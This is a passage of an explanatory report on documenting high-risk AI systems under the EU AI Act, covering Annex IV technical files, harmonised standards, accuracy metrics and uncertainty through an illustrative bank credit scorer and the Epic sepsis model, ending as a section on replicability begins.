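# Documenting AI models for accuracy, replicability and explainability, and why many models resist explanation

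## What the AI Act requires to be documented, and of whom

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and regulates AI systems by risk. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service last updated in October 2026, sets out four tiers: prohibited practices, high-risk systems with extensive duties, systems with only transparency duties, and all other systems, which the law does not regulate. The maker of a high-risk system must write a technical file about it. Officials who had no part in building the system will judge it largely from that file, so the file ought to show how accurate the system is, how its maker arrived at the reported results, and how a user can interpret the outputs.

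Most such systems are built around a model, a mathematical function that turns inputs into outputs. In training, a computer runs the function on thousands of past cases with recorded outcomes, measures how far its outputs are from those outcomes, and adjusts the numbers inside the function (its parameters) to reduce the error. The trained model can predict well even though nobody chose its rule or knows why it treats one case differently from another. The high-risk rules apply to the AI system, which is the model together with the software, interface and instructions around it.

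An invented bank, for which all figures are illustrative, offers private customers loans of up to €30,000. Its model uses 40 facts about an applicant, such as income, existing debts and missed payments, to estimate the probability that the applicant will default within twelve months. The software around the model converts that probability into a score between 0 and 1,000 and shows the score, with a recommendation to approve or refuse the loan, to a loan officer, who makes the decision.

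### Who writes the file, and for which systems

The duty to document falls on the provider, which is whoever develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. A deployer is whoever uses the system under their own authority. If a bank buys a scoring product from a software house, the software house is the provider and writes the technical file, and the bank is the deployer. A bank that builds and uses its own scorer holds both roles, so its modelling team writes the file and its loan officers work with the result. AESIA (2025), Spain's supervisory agency for AI, wrote its guide to the technical file for providers alone. In AESIA's reading, a deployer may receive some of the contents, such as the instructions, but does not help prepare them.

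A provider cannot document bought-in parts if their supplier keeps the details secret. Article 25 of the Act, as amended in July 2026 by the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), addresses this problem. A firm that supplies a model, tool or component for a high-risk system must agree in writing with the provider on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. Under the same article, a firm that turns someone else's ordinary system into a high-risk one becomes the new provider. The original maker must then give it documentation, details of known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing, unless the maker had clearly specified that the system must not be put to high-risk use.

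A system can become high-risk in two ways, according to Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026). It may be a safety component of a product that needs an outside safety assessment under the EU laws in Annex I, such as those on lifts and toys. Or its purpose may appear in Annex III, a list of sensitive uses that includes employment decisions and insurance pricing. Point 5(b) of that list, as DLA Piper (2026) quotes it, covers systems "intended to be used to evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons" or to establish their credit score. The only exception within that point is fraud detection, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight*.

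Whether a system is high-risk depends on the purpose its provider declares, so it can be high-risk before anyone has used it. Mondaq draws this from the draft classification guidelines that the European Commission, the EU's executive, published in May 2026. William Fry, an Irish law firm, reads the same draft to mean that a system that scores creditworthiness stays high-risk whatever else it does. There is an exception for Annex III systems that pose no significant risk of harm, for example because they do not materially influence a decision. The bank could hardly use this exception, because it built the score to influence decisions.

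### What goes into the file

According to the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 11* page, the provider must draw up the file before the system is placed on the market or put into service, and must keep it up to date afterwards. The file must show that the system meets the Act's requirements and give authorities, "in a clear and comprehensive form", enough information to check this. An annex lists the nine items the file must contain at a minimum, and the Commission's *Annex IV* page reproduces them in full.

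Item 1 is a general description. The provider states the system's purpose, its own name, the version and how that version relates to earlier ones, the hardware and software that the system runs on or works with, and the form in which customers receive it. A description of the user interface and the instructions for use also belong here. The bank might open with: *Scorer 3.2 estimates the probability that a private applicant for a loan of up to €30,000 will default within twelve months. It replaces version 3.1 and takes its data from the bank's application software.*

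Item 2 is by far the longest, with eight sub-points on how the provider built and tested the system. It begins with design. The provider describes its development methods, including any pre-trained systems or tools from third parties, then the general logic of the system, the key design choices with the reasons and assumptions behind them, and what the system optimises for. It also explains how the software components fit together and what computing resources it used. One phrase in the middle of all this is easy to read past: the provider must record its decisions about "any possible trade-off" in the technical solutions it adopted to meet the Act's requirements. Accuracy is one of those requirements and transparency is another, so a provider that gave up some of one to get more of the other has to write that down. The annex does not prescribe which way to choose. The bank's entry, with illustrative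 figures: *The model adds up 600 small decision trees. We also built a twelve-line scorecard that a loan officer can work through by hand. Given one borrower who defaulted and one who repaid, the scorecard gave the defaulter the higher risk in 76 pairs out of 100 and the trees did so in 81. We kept the trees.*

The provider also supplies datasheets, which are structured descriptions of each data set that record where the data came from, how the provider obtained and selected them, what they cover, and how they were labelled and cleaned. With illustrative figures, part of a datasheet for a credit model might read: *We trained on 120,000 loans that the bank granted between 2018 and 2023. A loan counts as defaulted after 90 days without payment. The set contains no applicants whom the bank refused.* The last sentence is the kind that a hurried author leaves out, but it describes a real problem.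 The bank never learned whether the people it refused would have repaid, so the model has no outcomes for them, yet it will score people like them.

Testing has its own sub-point, and it is the most concrete one in the annex. The provider must describe its validation and testing procedures, the data it used for them, and its metrics for accuracy, robustness and potentially discriminatory impacts. It must also include the test logs and all test reports, "dated and signed by the responsible persons". A summary figure on a slide will not do, since somebody has to put a name to each report. *Test run 14, 9 November 2026: 30,000 loans from 2024, none of which we used in training. Log and report attached, signed by the head of model validation.*

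The rest of item 2 covers cybersecurity, an assessment of the human oversight that the system needs, and any changes that the provider has planned in advance. For a credit scorer the planned changes matter a good deal, because lending conditions shift and the model goes stale. *Each January we retrain the model on the newest six years of loans, and we release the new version only if it passes the tests in this file.*

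Item 3 of the annex covers how the system behaves. The provider must describe the system's capabilities and limitations, including its expected overall accuracy and its accuracy for the specific persons or groups on whom it is meant to be used. An overall figure can hide a group for which the system works badly, as the bank's illustrative entry shows: *The model gives the defaulter the higher risk in 81 pairs out of 100, but in only 71 out of 100 among applicants under 25, who have short credit histories.* The provider must also list foreseeable unintended outcomes, sources of risk to health, safety and fundamental rights, and any specifications for the input data.

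Item 4 takes up a single line in the annex. The provider must describe why its performance metrics suit this particular system. Short as it is, the item forces an author to defend the choice of yardstick as well as the reading on it. *Only 4 borrowers in 100 default (illustrative), so a model that never predicted a default would be right 96% of the time. We therefore report how well the model ranks borrowers.*

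Under item 5 the provider describes its risk management system, the continuing process that Article 9 of the Act requires for finding risks and reducing them. *Risk 7: the model underrates people who moved to the country recently and have no credit history here. A loan officer reviews every refusal of an applicant with less than two years of local history.* Item 6 is a record of the changes that the provider has made over the system's life: *Version 3.2 drops the applicant's postcode, which in two cities stood in for ethnic origin.*

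Item 7 lists the harmonised standards the provider applied. These are European technical standards with a special legal effect. Where the provider applied none, it must describe in detail how it met the requirements and list any other standards or specifications it used. At the end of 2026, most of the bank's file falls under this second case: *We applied EN 18286:2026 for quality management. No harmonised standard yet covers accuracy, transparency or human oversight, so the parts of this file on those subjects describe our own solutions.* Item 8 is a copy of the EU declaration of conformity, the provider's formal statement that the system meets the rules.

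Finally, the provider describes how it will evaluate the system's performance once people are using it, and attaches a monitoring plan. For example, the provider of a credit model might plan to compare predicted with actual defaults every quarter, and to re-examine the model if the two differ by more than a fifth (an illustrative limit). The original Act provided for a binding template for this plan. The European Union's amending regulation dropped it so that providers can fit the monitoring to their own organisation, and requires the Commission to publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027.

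Article 18, which AESIA reproduces, requires the provider to keep the file available to the authorities for ten years after the system reaches the market or enters service. Financial institutions subject to EU rules on internal governance keep it as part of the documentation that financial services law already requires, so a bank maintains a single archive, though two supervisors may inspect it.

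### Logs, instructions for use and human oversight

The technical documentation set out in Annex IV is for the authorities, but it also reflects Articles 12, 13 and 14, which concern the system in daily use.

Article 12 covers the logs of events that a system makes automatically while it runs. These are separate from the test logs in the file, which record what happened when the provider tried the system out. According to Recital 71, an explanatory passage of the Act that AESIA quotes, the automatic logs should cover the system's whole lifetime and provide traceability, so that people can find out afterwards how the system performed. For the bank, a useful log entry would hold the time, the model version, the 40 inputs, the score and what the loan officer then did. Because the bank retrains the model every January, a complaint about a refusal from two years ago would be hard to investigate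 without the version number.

Article 13 concerns what the deployer receives. Its first paragraph, on the European Commission's *Article 13* page, requires a design that makes the working of the system "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system’s output" and to put that output to appropriate use. The provider must also supply instructions for use that are "concise, complete, correct and clear", as well as accessible and comprehensible to deployers. The article then lists the minimum contents, and many of them repeat the technical file in a form that a user can act on:

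- the system's purpose, and the level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the provider has tested and that a deployer can expect, with the metrics and any known circumstances that could change that level;
- known or foreseeable circumstances in which use, or reasonably foreseeable misuse, may lead to risks to health, safety or fundamental rights;
- performance for specific groups, and specifications for the input data, "when appropriate";
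- "where applicable", the system's technical ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output, and information that enables deployers to interpret that output;
- the human oversight measures, the hardware and maintenance that the system needs, its expected lifetime, and how to collect, store and interpret the logs.

A provider must always state the level of accuracy, but must describe the system's ability to help explain an output only "where applicable". The article has no test for when that is. An author who decides that the requirement does not apply would be wise to record the reason in the file.

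Article 14 requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to interpret the output, disregard or override it, and stop the system. The Act requires this oversight of systems already classed as high-risk, and Mondaq notes that having a human in the loop does not take a system out of that class, which providers sometimes get backwards. The technical file and the instructions must both describe the oversight measures, including the technical ones that help deployers interpret outputs. The bank's entry could be: *The loan officer sees the five inputs that moved each score most, displayed beside it, and can set the score aside by entering a reason.* Establishing whether those five inputs really moved the score most is a separate and difficult problem.

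All of these documents address authorities or deployers. None goes to the applicant, who has a separate right to an explanation under Article 86.

### When the duties begin

The high-risk duties for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but on 8 July that year the EU adopted the amending regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, including the bank's scorer, and on 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk because of the products they belong to. The EU's stated reasons are that technical standards and national authorities were late, and that keeping the old date would have raised compliance costs without justification.

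Systems already in use get a grace period. If the first unit of a given type and model was lawfully on the market or in service before the relevant date, the provider can keep supplying further units without new obligations as long as the design stays the same. A significant change to the design triggers the full set of duties. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes. The bank plans to launch Scorer 3.2 in January 2028, so the rules apply to it from the first day. If the bank had launched it a few months earlier, it would have been unclear whether yearly retraining counted as a significant design change, because the recital that explains the grace period refers to changes of design and does not mention retraining.

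Smaller firms may provide the Annex IV contents in a simplified way, using a form that the Commission must create. Notified bodies, the independent organisations that assess some high-risk systems, must accept that form. The original Act offered it to small and medium-sized enterprises, and the amendment added "small mid-caps". According to Orrick, these are firms with fewer than 750 employees and either a turnover of at most €150 million or a balance sheet of at most €129 million. A start-up that sells credit scores could use the form while a large bank could not, but the Act's requirements for the system itself are the same for both.

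### How harmonised standards work, and where they stand

A standard is a technical document that experts agree on and firms can choose to follow. The European Commission's answers to common questions describe how one becomes a harmonised standard. The Commission first sends a request to the European standards bodies, which for AI are CEN and CENELEC. Experts from industry, academia and civil society draft the text in the two bodies' joint committee, JTC 21. The Commission then checks the finished standard against the law and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

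Citation gives the standard its legal force. If a provider follows a cited standard, it gets a "presumption of conformity", which means that authorities must assume the system meets the requirements the standard covers unless they can prove otherwise. This is very useful to the provider because it narrows any dispute from whether its method was good enough to whether it followed the standard. The presumption applies only to the requirements the standard covers, so following a standard on quality management doesn't create a presumption that the system meets the accuracy requirements.

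The Commission asked for standards in ten areas, among them logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and quality management. Its first request, made in May 2023, set a deadline of April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline and an extended one of August 2025, according to the European Parliament's briefing. A European standard normally goes through an enquiry, in which national members comment and vote, and then a formal vote. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced an October 2025 decision that AI standards with a positive enquiry could skip the formal vote, and that the committee would deal with any comments in the next version. The two bodies called the measure exceptional and temporary, but it means that a first edition may come out with known objections unanswered, and a provider that builds its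 file on one should expect a revision.

One standard, EN 18286, is complete. It sets requirements for a provider's quality management system, the internal procedures a firm uses to keep its development and testing in order. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presented it in July as the first standard to support the Act. Digital Policy Alert (2026), a service that tracks regulation, gives 14 October 2026 as the date it takes legal effect as a harmonised standard.

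The others remain drafts. The prefix "prEN" marks a draft European standard. The table follows the list in *AI ACT and Standardization*, a July 2026 data sheet from Portail Qualité, Luxembourg's government portal on quality and standards. As of 21 October 2026, the European Parliament's researchers still found that only the one harmonised standard was finished.

| Subject | Document | Stage |
|---|---|---|
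| Quality management | EN 18286:2026 | Harmonised standard since 14 October 2026 |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | Draft; went out for enquiry in May 2026 |
| Transparency | prEN 18229-2 | Draft |
| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | Draft |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Draft |
| Quality and governance of data sets | prEN 18284 | Draft |
| Bias | prEN 18283 | Draft |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Draft |
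| Accuracy, for computer vision only | prEN 18281 | Draft |

The enquiry date for logging comes from the draft itself, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). The accuracy row is the discouraging one for the bank, because the only major European draft on the Luxembourg list with accuracy in its title concerns systems that process images. The nearest match for a credit scorer is ISO/IEC 4213, an international project on measuring performance in tasks such as classification and regression, which was also unfinished in July. European bodies can adopt international standards, so it may yet reach the bank.

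The way the standards are being drafted has also drawn complaints. In the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), dated 27 November, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called on the Commission to ensure that the drafting is more open. It is reasonable to want to follow this work, because the standards will determine in practice what "sufficiently transparent" means for thousands of firms.

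### What the Act leaves open

Annex IV requires the provider to state the level of accuracy it expects, and Article 15 requires that level to be appropriate, but none of these provisions sets a numerical minimum. The provider must also hand over signed test reports, but no provision specifies how closely a second run of the same test must match the first. The deployer must be able to interpret the output, though the Act contains no measure of how well the deployer must be able to do so.

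EU product law normally sets out its aims as "essential requirements" and leaves the technical detail to standards. The JRC, the Commission's research centre, describes the AI Act in the same way, saying that the law lays down what high-risk systems must achieve and technical standards define how. The European Commission likewise describes harmonised standards as translating legal requirements into technical specifications. This arrangement makes sense because no single number in a statute could suit every use. A ranking that is right in 81 pairs out of 100 may be respectable for consumer loans but would be alarming in a device that detects pedestrians.

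The second layer is mostly missing, and it may turn out less detailed than providers hope. EN 18286 is not specific to any sector, and neither is the draft on human oversight, judging by the scope note in *prSRPS EN 18229-3:2026* (2026), the project record from Serbia's standards institute (ISS). A standard written for every sector can explain how to choose and report a level. It is unlikely to specify that 81 is enough for a bank and 76 is not, or how much a loan officer must understand about a score before acting on it. The bank will have to set those levels itself and justify them in the file.

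## Measuring accuracy and deciding how much is enough

Article 15 of the AI Act, as worded on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires high-risk systems to "achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle. The accuracy figures in the instructions for use come from metrics, formulas that turn test results into a number. According to the European Commission's *Recital 74* page, the appropriate level depends on the system's purpose and on the "generally acknowledged state of the art". The recital also urges providers to avoid misleading statements when they pass the figures on, which is harder than it sounds because a correct figure can still mislead.

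Statisticians use "accuracy" to mean the share of predictions that are correct. In early 2022, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties objected that the draft law relied on this kind of measure, by which a cancer test can look excellent while missing many cancers. The European Commission dealt with the objection in its *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), which defines accuracy as the capability of a system "to perform the task for which it has been designed" and treats statistical accuracy as one of several possible metrics. The provider therefore has to work out what performing the task means before it can measure accuracy.

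*Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) divides assessing accuracy into four choices: which metrics to use, how to balance them, how to measure them, and what result to accept. Each choice involves a judgement about which errors matter, even if it looks purely technical. The paper's example is an app for detecting melanoma, a skin cancer, with a claimed accuracy of 99.8%. Melanoma is so rare in the general population that an app that always answered "no melanoma" could score about as well. The headline cited in the paper gives 99.8% as the accuracy "in ruling out cancer", which suggests a different metric, the share of all-clears that were right. That share is also high for almost any test when the disease is rare.

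### Choosing a metric

Suppose, with illustrative figures here and in the rest of the bank's example, that 10,000 people apply for a loan, that the bank lends to all of them as an experiment, and that 500 default. That is 5 in 100, slightly more than among the borrowers whom the bank normally accepts. The software flags everyone whose estimated probability of default is above a cut-off, which in ordinary business means a recommendation to refuse. When the bank compares the flags with what happened, it gets four counts, which statisticians arrange in a "confusion matrix":

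| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defaulted | 350 true positives (TP) | 150 false negatives (FN) | 500 |
| Repaid | 950 false positives (FP) | 8,550 true negatives (TN) | 9,500 |

Several common metrics are ratios of these counts. The next table compares the scorer with a rule that simply predicts that everyone will repay.

| Metric | Formula | "Everyone repays" | Scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
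| Statistical accuracy | (TP + TN) / all cases | 95% | 89% |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 0% | 70% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | no flags, so no value | 27% |
| F1-score | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 0 | 0.39 |
| Balanced accuracy | average of recall and TN / (TN + FP) | 50% | 80% |

The useless rule beats the scorer by six points on statistical accuracy, although it catches no defaulters. Recall is the share of defaulters that the scorer catches. Precision is the share of its flags that are right. The scorer's precision is 27%, so nearly three out of four applicants it flags would have repaid. The F1-score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low. Balanced accuracy gives defaulters and repayers equal weight, however few defaulters there are.

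All five figures change when the bank moves the cut-off, but AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not. The curve plots recall against the share of repayers wrongly flagged, at every possible cut-off. The area under it equals the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk than a randomly chosen repayer, with ties counting as half. The bank's "81 pairs out of 100" is therefore an AUROC of 0.81, where guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1. AUROC is useful for comparing models because nobody has to agree on a cut-off first. For the same reason, it doesn't show how many people the bank will wrongly refuse. *Transforming sepsis management*, a medical review, makes the same point about hospital alarms, which need recall and precision measured at the level that will trigger an alert.

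An AUROC does not check the probabilities themselves either. A model is calibrated if, among all the applicants to whom it gives a probability p, a share p really do default:

P(default | predicted probability = p) = p

To test calibration, the bank sorts applicants into bands of predicted risk and counts the defaults in each. Of 1,000 applicants with a predicted risk of about 8%, about 80 should default. Halving every predicted probability would not change the AUROC, because the applicants would stay in the same order, but the loan officer would see 4% for applicants whose actual risk was 8%. A system whose stated purpose is to estimate a probability needs a calibration result in its documentation.

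Machine learning researchers mostly use metrics to compare models, and a single conventional score is often enough for that. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues warn that providers may carry this habit into compliance, where they should ask how each kind of error affects people in the setting where the system is used.

### Balancing one error against another

A lower cut-off catches more defaulters but also flags more people who would have repaid, so the bank has to decide how many wrongful flags it will accept for each extra defaulter caught. One way to decide is to estimate the cost of each error. Suppose a missed default costs the bank €5,000 on average and a wrongful flag costs €300 in lost profit. If the bank lends to everyone, the 500 defaults cost €2.5 million. With the scorer, the 150 missed defaults cost €750,000 and the 950 wrongful flags cost €285,000, for a total of about €1.04 million.

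The bank can use the same costs to set the cut-off for flagging applicants. Flagging an applicant with a probability of default p saves €5,000 × p on average and costs €300 × (1 − p), so it pays when p is above 300 / 5,300, or about 5.7%. If the model is badly calibrated, applicants it scores at 5.7% will default at a different rate, and the bank will set the cut-off in the wrong place.

The €300 is the weak point in this calculation because it covers only the bank's loss. An applicant whom the bank wrongly refuses may borrow elsewhere at a higher rate, or go without the car she needs to get to work. If the full cost of a wrongful flag were more than about €1,840, using the scorer at this cut-off would do more damage than lending to everybody. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues raise a more basic objection, which is that weighting two errors assumes the harms can be traded against each other.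 In their medical example, this means setting a patient's death against the efficiency of a health service. The assumption is easier to accept for consumer loans, but the file should still state it.

Some providers fold the balance into the metric. The general F-score has a parameter β (beta) that sets how much recall counts relative to precision:

Fβ = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

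The same scorer gets 0.39 with β = 1 and 0.53 with β = 2, which favours recall. Because the effect of β is not linear, a reader can hardly work back from 0.53 to the judgement that produced it. A weighted sum of metrics would be easier to follow. Separate figures are more transparent still, although the provider must still make that judgement when setting a minimum for each. Annex IV expressly requires separate figures for groups of people but not for each metric. Printing the four counts is still worthwhile, because they take up one line and an inspector can calculate everything in the second table from them.

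### Test data, and how much a figure can bear

The bank must measure all this on people who resemble its future applicants and whose data was not used to train the model. The usual method is stratified sampling, in which the provider draws a test set that keeps the proportions of chosen characteristics, such as age, sex and outcome. With many characteristics, some combinations become so rare that the provider needs an enormous data set or must accept an imperfect match. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues warn that a test set can then contain the right shares of women and of Black patients and still be a poor guide to how the system performs for Black women. They also advise putting all of a patient's medical images in either the training set or the test set, so that the test resembles use on new patients. A bank should do the same with people who apply more than once, which also prevents one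 form of data leakage.

Even a representative sample leaves some uncertainty, since another 10,000 applicants would have produced slightly different counts. For recall, the usual approximation of the 95% margin is

±1.96 × √(r × (1 − r) / n)

where r is the measured recall and n is the number of defaulters in the test. With r = 0.70 and n = 500 the margin is about 4 percentage points. The n counts defaulters only, so a test on 10,000 people gives much less certainty about recall than its size suggests.

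If 40 applicants under 25 defaulted and the scorer caught 28, recall is again 70%, but the margin is about 14 points, so the true figure could plausibly lie between 56% and 84%. Such a wide margin limits what the required accuracy figures for specific groups can show. Had the scorer caught only 24 of the 40, recall would have been 60% for young applicants against 70% overall, and nobody could tell whether the model works worse for them or the test happened to contain hard cases. It is easier to make the opposite mistake and treat two matching figures of 70% as good evidence of equal treatment, when a sample of 40 defaulters makes them very weak evidence.

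To get the margin for young applicants down to 4 points, the bank would need about 500 defaulters under 25. It could pool several years of loans, though this would mean using older data, or add more young applicants to the test. Until then, it should report the group's recall with its interval rather than omit the group or give only a percentage. For example, it could write: *The scorer caught 28 of 40 defaulters under 25 (70%; 95% interval 56–84%). From this test, we cannot rule out a much lower recall for this group than for other applicants. We will repeat the test once we have 200 defaulters in the group.* With 200 defaulters, the margin would still be about 6 points.

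For metrics without such a simple formula, most practitioners use bootstrapping. A computer draws 10,000 cases at random from the 10,000 in the test set, putting each one back so it can be drawn again, and recalculates the metric. It repeats this perhaps a thousand times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Like the formula, a bootstrap measures only the random variation from sampling one population, so the interval can be very narrow and still be wrong for next year's customers.

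Precision is especially sensitive to changes in the population. If the scorer still catches 70% of defaulters and flags 10% of repayers, but the default rate among applicants halves to 2.5%, precision falls from 27% to 15%. If the default rate instead doubles to 10%, precision rises to 44%. A provider that sells the scorer to three banks with these different default rates could truthfully declare any of the three figures. Precision could vary even more if the model also became worse at separating defaulters from repayers in some populations.

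### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a reaction to infection in which a patient's organs begin to fail. In 2018 Epic Systems, a US maker of hospital software, released a model that scored each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83.

Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan then tested the model on 38,455 stays in their health system. Their 2021 paper, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, found an AUROC of 0.63, with a 95% interval of 0.62 to 0.64. At the alert level they examined, the model missed 1,709 of 2,552 patients with sepsis, a recall of 33%, and raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients. Only 12% of the alerts were correct, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.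 On these counts, Epic's model had a statistical accuracy of about 80%, while a system that never raised an alert would have had 93%.

Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study. Karandeep Singh, a co-author of the study, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides had defined sepsis differently. Epic had counted the cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, although hospitals differ in how they bill. It had also dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. To a degree, then, the model had learned to predict what doctors had already noticed. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of the US health authorities and discarded scores that came after a clinician had intervened. An alarm is most useful before anyone has noticed the problem, so the Michigan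 test came closer to measuring the intended task.

Other hospitals got other results. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests of the first version with AUROCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. Epic brought out a second version in November 2022. As *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes it, this version trains on each hospital's own data and uses a consensus clinical definition of sepsis. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. At each one they set the alert level so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases:

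| Health system | AUROC (95% interval) | Alert level (score from 0 to 100) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 (0.81–0.83) | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 (0.85–0.86) | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 (0.90–0.91) | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 (0.92–0.93) | 35 | 20% |

The new version beat the old one everywhere, and this time Epic's own figure for it, 0.83 to 0.86, was about right or even too low. The intervals for Michigan and MetroHealth are narrow but far apart, so each describes one health system well and would mislead a buyer in the other. If Michigan copied Emory's alert level, it would also get far fewer alerts and miss many more cases.

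Two further details of the test affect how its results should be read. The AUROCs in the table count each hospital visit once. When Wong and colleagues instead counted every 15-minute score over the whole stay, Emory's AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.76. They also left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis in their first hour and had no blood count by then, because Epic advises against relying on scores at that point. At Michigan these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases. Neither decision was improper, but a hospital that read only the AUROC would not know that the model had no reliable scores for these patients.

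The study recommends that hospitals test the model locally. More than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025, so bad results alone do not take a product out of service. A provider of credit scorers could similarly use its own file to name the population behind each figure, define what counted as a default and when, and give the range across customers instead of the average.

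### Ways to justify a threshold

Once the bank has its figures, it must decide whether they are good enough, and it can start by comparing the scorer with people. Suppose loan officers read the same 10,000 files, also flagged 1,300 applicants, and caught 290 defaulters. The scorer caught 350, but the bank must still choose a standard. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues ask whether a system should be compared with the average human or the best one, and whether it must do better on every metric or only one. The answers depend largely on the system's role. In their example, a system that replaces a dermatologist's regular check-ups should outperform dermatologists, while one that only supplements visits to a general practitioner may be acceptable even if it performs less well. The bank also cannot tell from its ordinary records how often the officers were wrong to refuse applicants, because it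 has no outcomes for the people they refused.

Comparing a model with the existing system is cleaner. The bank can run versions 3.1 and 3.2 on the same applicants, so differences between populations don't affect the result. But a model can beat a poor predecessor and still perform poorly. Epic's second version outperformed the first at all four health systems, yet at least 74% of its alerts were false. An entirely new use has no predecessor to compare against.

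Cost of error is attractive because it measures consequences directly. A provider can use it to choose the best cut-off and the best of several candidates, but not to establish whether the best candidate is good enough. A loss of €1.04 million instead of €2.5 million only proves that the scorer is better than no scorer. The prices are also the provider's own estimates, so an author can adjust them to get a particular answer. Showing the result at more than one price would help. At €1,000 per wrongful flag, for instance, the scorer's total rises to €1.7 million.

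Article 8 of the Act requires the provider to take the state of the art into account. The European Commission's standardisation request defines this as a developed stage of technical capability that the field accepts as good practice, which need not include the latest experimental research. The bank therefore doesn't have to match the newest research results, but it does need to know how accurate good scoring models are. Published figures are an unreliable guide because they come from other lenders' customers. If a rival reports an AUROC of 0.85 and the bank has 0.81, the bank's model may be worse or its applicants may be harder to rank. A fairer test is to run an established method on the bank's own data, as the bank did with its twelve-line scorecard.

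None of these justifications is sufficient alone, so a sensible file will use at least two. It should also give the date on which the provider set the threshold, since a threshold picked after seeing the results proves very little. The bank also has to decide which part of the interval must meet the threshold. If it requires a recall of at least 65%, the overall result of 66–74% passes in full, but the result for applicants under 25, 56–84%, does not, although the central figure in both cases is 70%. Requiring the lower end to pass will fail some groups only because the bank has too little data on them, while checking only the central figure will let some groups pass by luck. The first rule seems better because it at least gives the bank a reason to collect the missing data.

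### Whether a standard should fix the numbers

The Commission asked for standards that, where justified, set out metrics for measuring the accuracy of certain kinds of system "against suitably defined levels". CEN-CENELEC has run the general accuracy standard, prEN 18229-4, as a separate project only since August 2026, and describes it, too, as not specific to any sector. Article 15 also requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, but in April 2026 Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues still found it uncertain whether anyone was developing them.

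There is a good case for more prescriptive rules. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes the Act's requirements as deliberately open-ended, leaving the provider to judge the risk and choose the remedy. In most cases the provider also assesses its own conformity, so it can choose the metric, test data and threshold, then judge its own results. CERRE's *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High Risk AI Systems* (2025), from a Brussels think tank on regulation, recommends common practices for each area of risk, which could include shared metrics, test procedures and standard test data sets. Deployers could then compare products, and providers would know in advance what to measure. EU law already sets fixed limits elsewhere. The directives on measuring instruments, mentioned in Recital 74, set maximum errors for devices such as shop scales.

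But a model that scores applicants has no equivalent of the reference weight an inspector uses to check a scale. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues conclude that uniform thresholds "cannot work" for the whole range of high-risk uses. Scientists do not agree on acceptable error rates across these fields, and standards bodies usually avoid hard questions of value. The figures in this section support this conclusion. A minimum statistical accuracy of 90% would reject the bank's scorer but accept a rule that predicts everyone will repay. A minimum precision of 25% would pass the scorer in a normal year and fail it when fewer people default. A legal minimum AUROC of 0.85 would have barred Epic's second version from Michigan but allowed it at the other three health systems.

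These objections rule out a single minimum accuracy for every use and weaken the case for any absolute minimum, but they don't count against CERRE's proposal. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) similarly hold that robustness depends on context and that standards should reflect this. A standard for consumer credit could require the four counts and a calibration check, define default, and set how many defaulters a group must contain before a provider may report a figure for it without a warning. It wouldn't require prior agreement on how much harm is tolerable. It could even include a relative minimum, such as beating a simple scorecard by a stated margin on the provider's own data.

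For now the bank has to write the rule as well as the result: *On 1 October 2026, before testing, we set two conditions: recall of at least 65%, with the whole 95% interval above that level, and error costs at least 40% below those of lending to everyone. In the test, recall was 70% (66–74%) and costs were 59% lower. Applicants under 25 did not meet the first condition, because the group contained only 40 defaulters. Until we have tested more, a second loan officer reviews every refusal in that group.*

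## Making results replicable

Suppose an official reads that the bank's scorer catches 70% of defaulters and asks whether anyone could get that result again. The question has four possible meanings:

- Same output: the finished model gives the same score when it receives the same application again.
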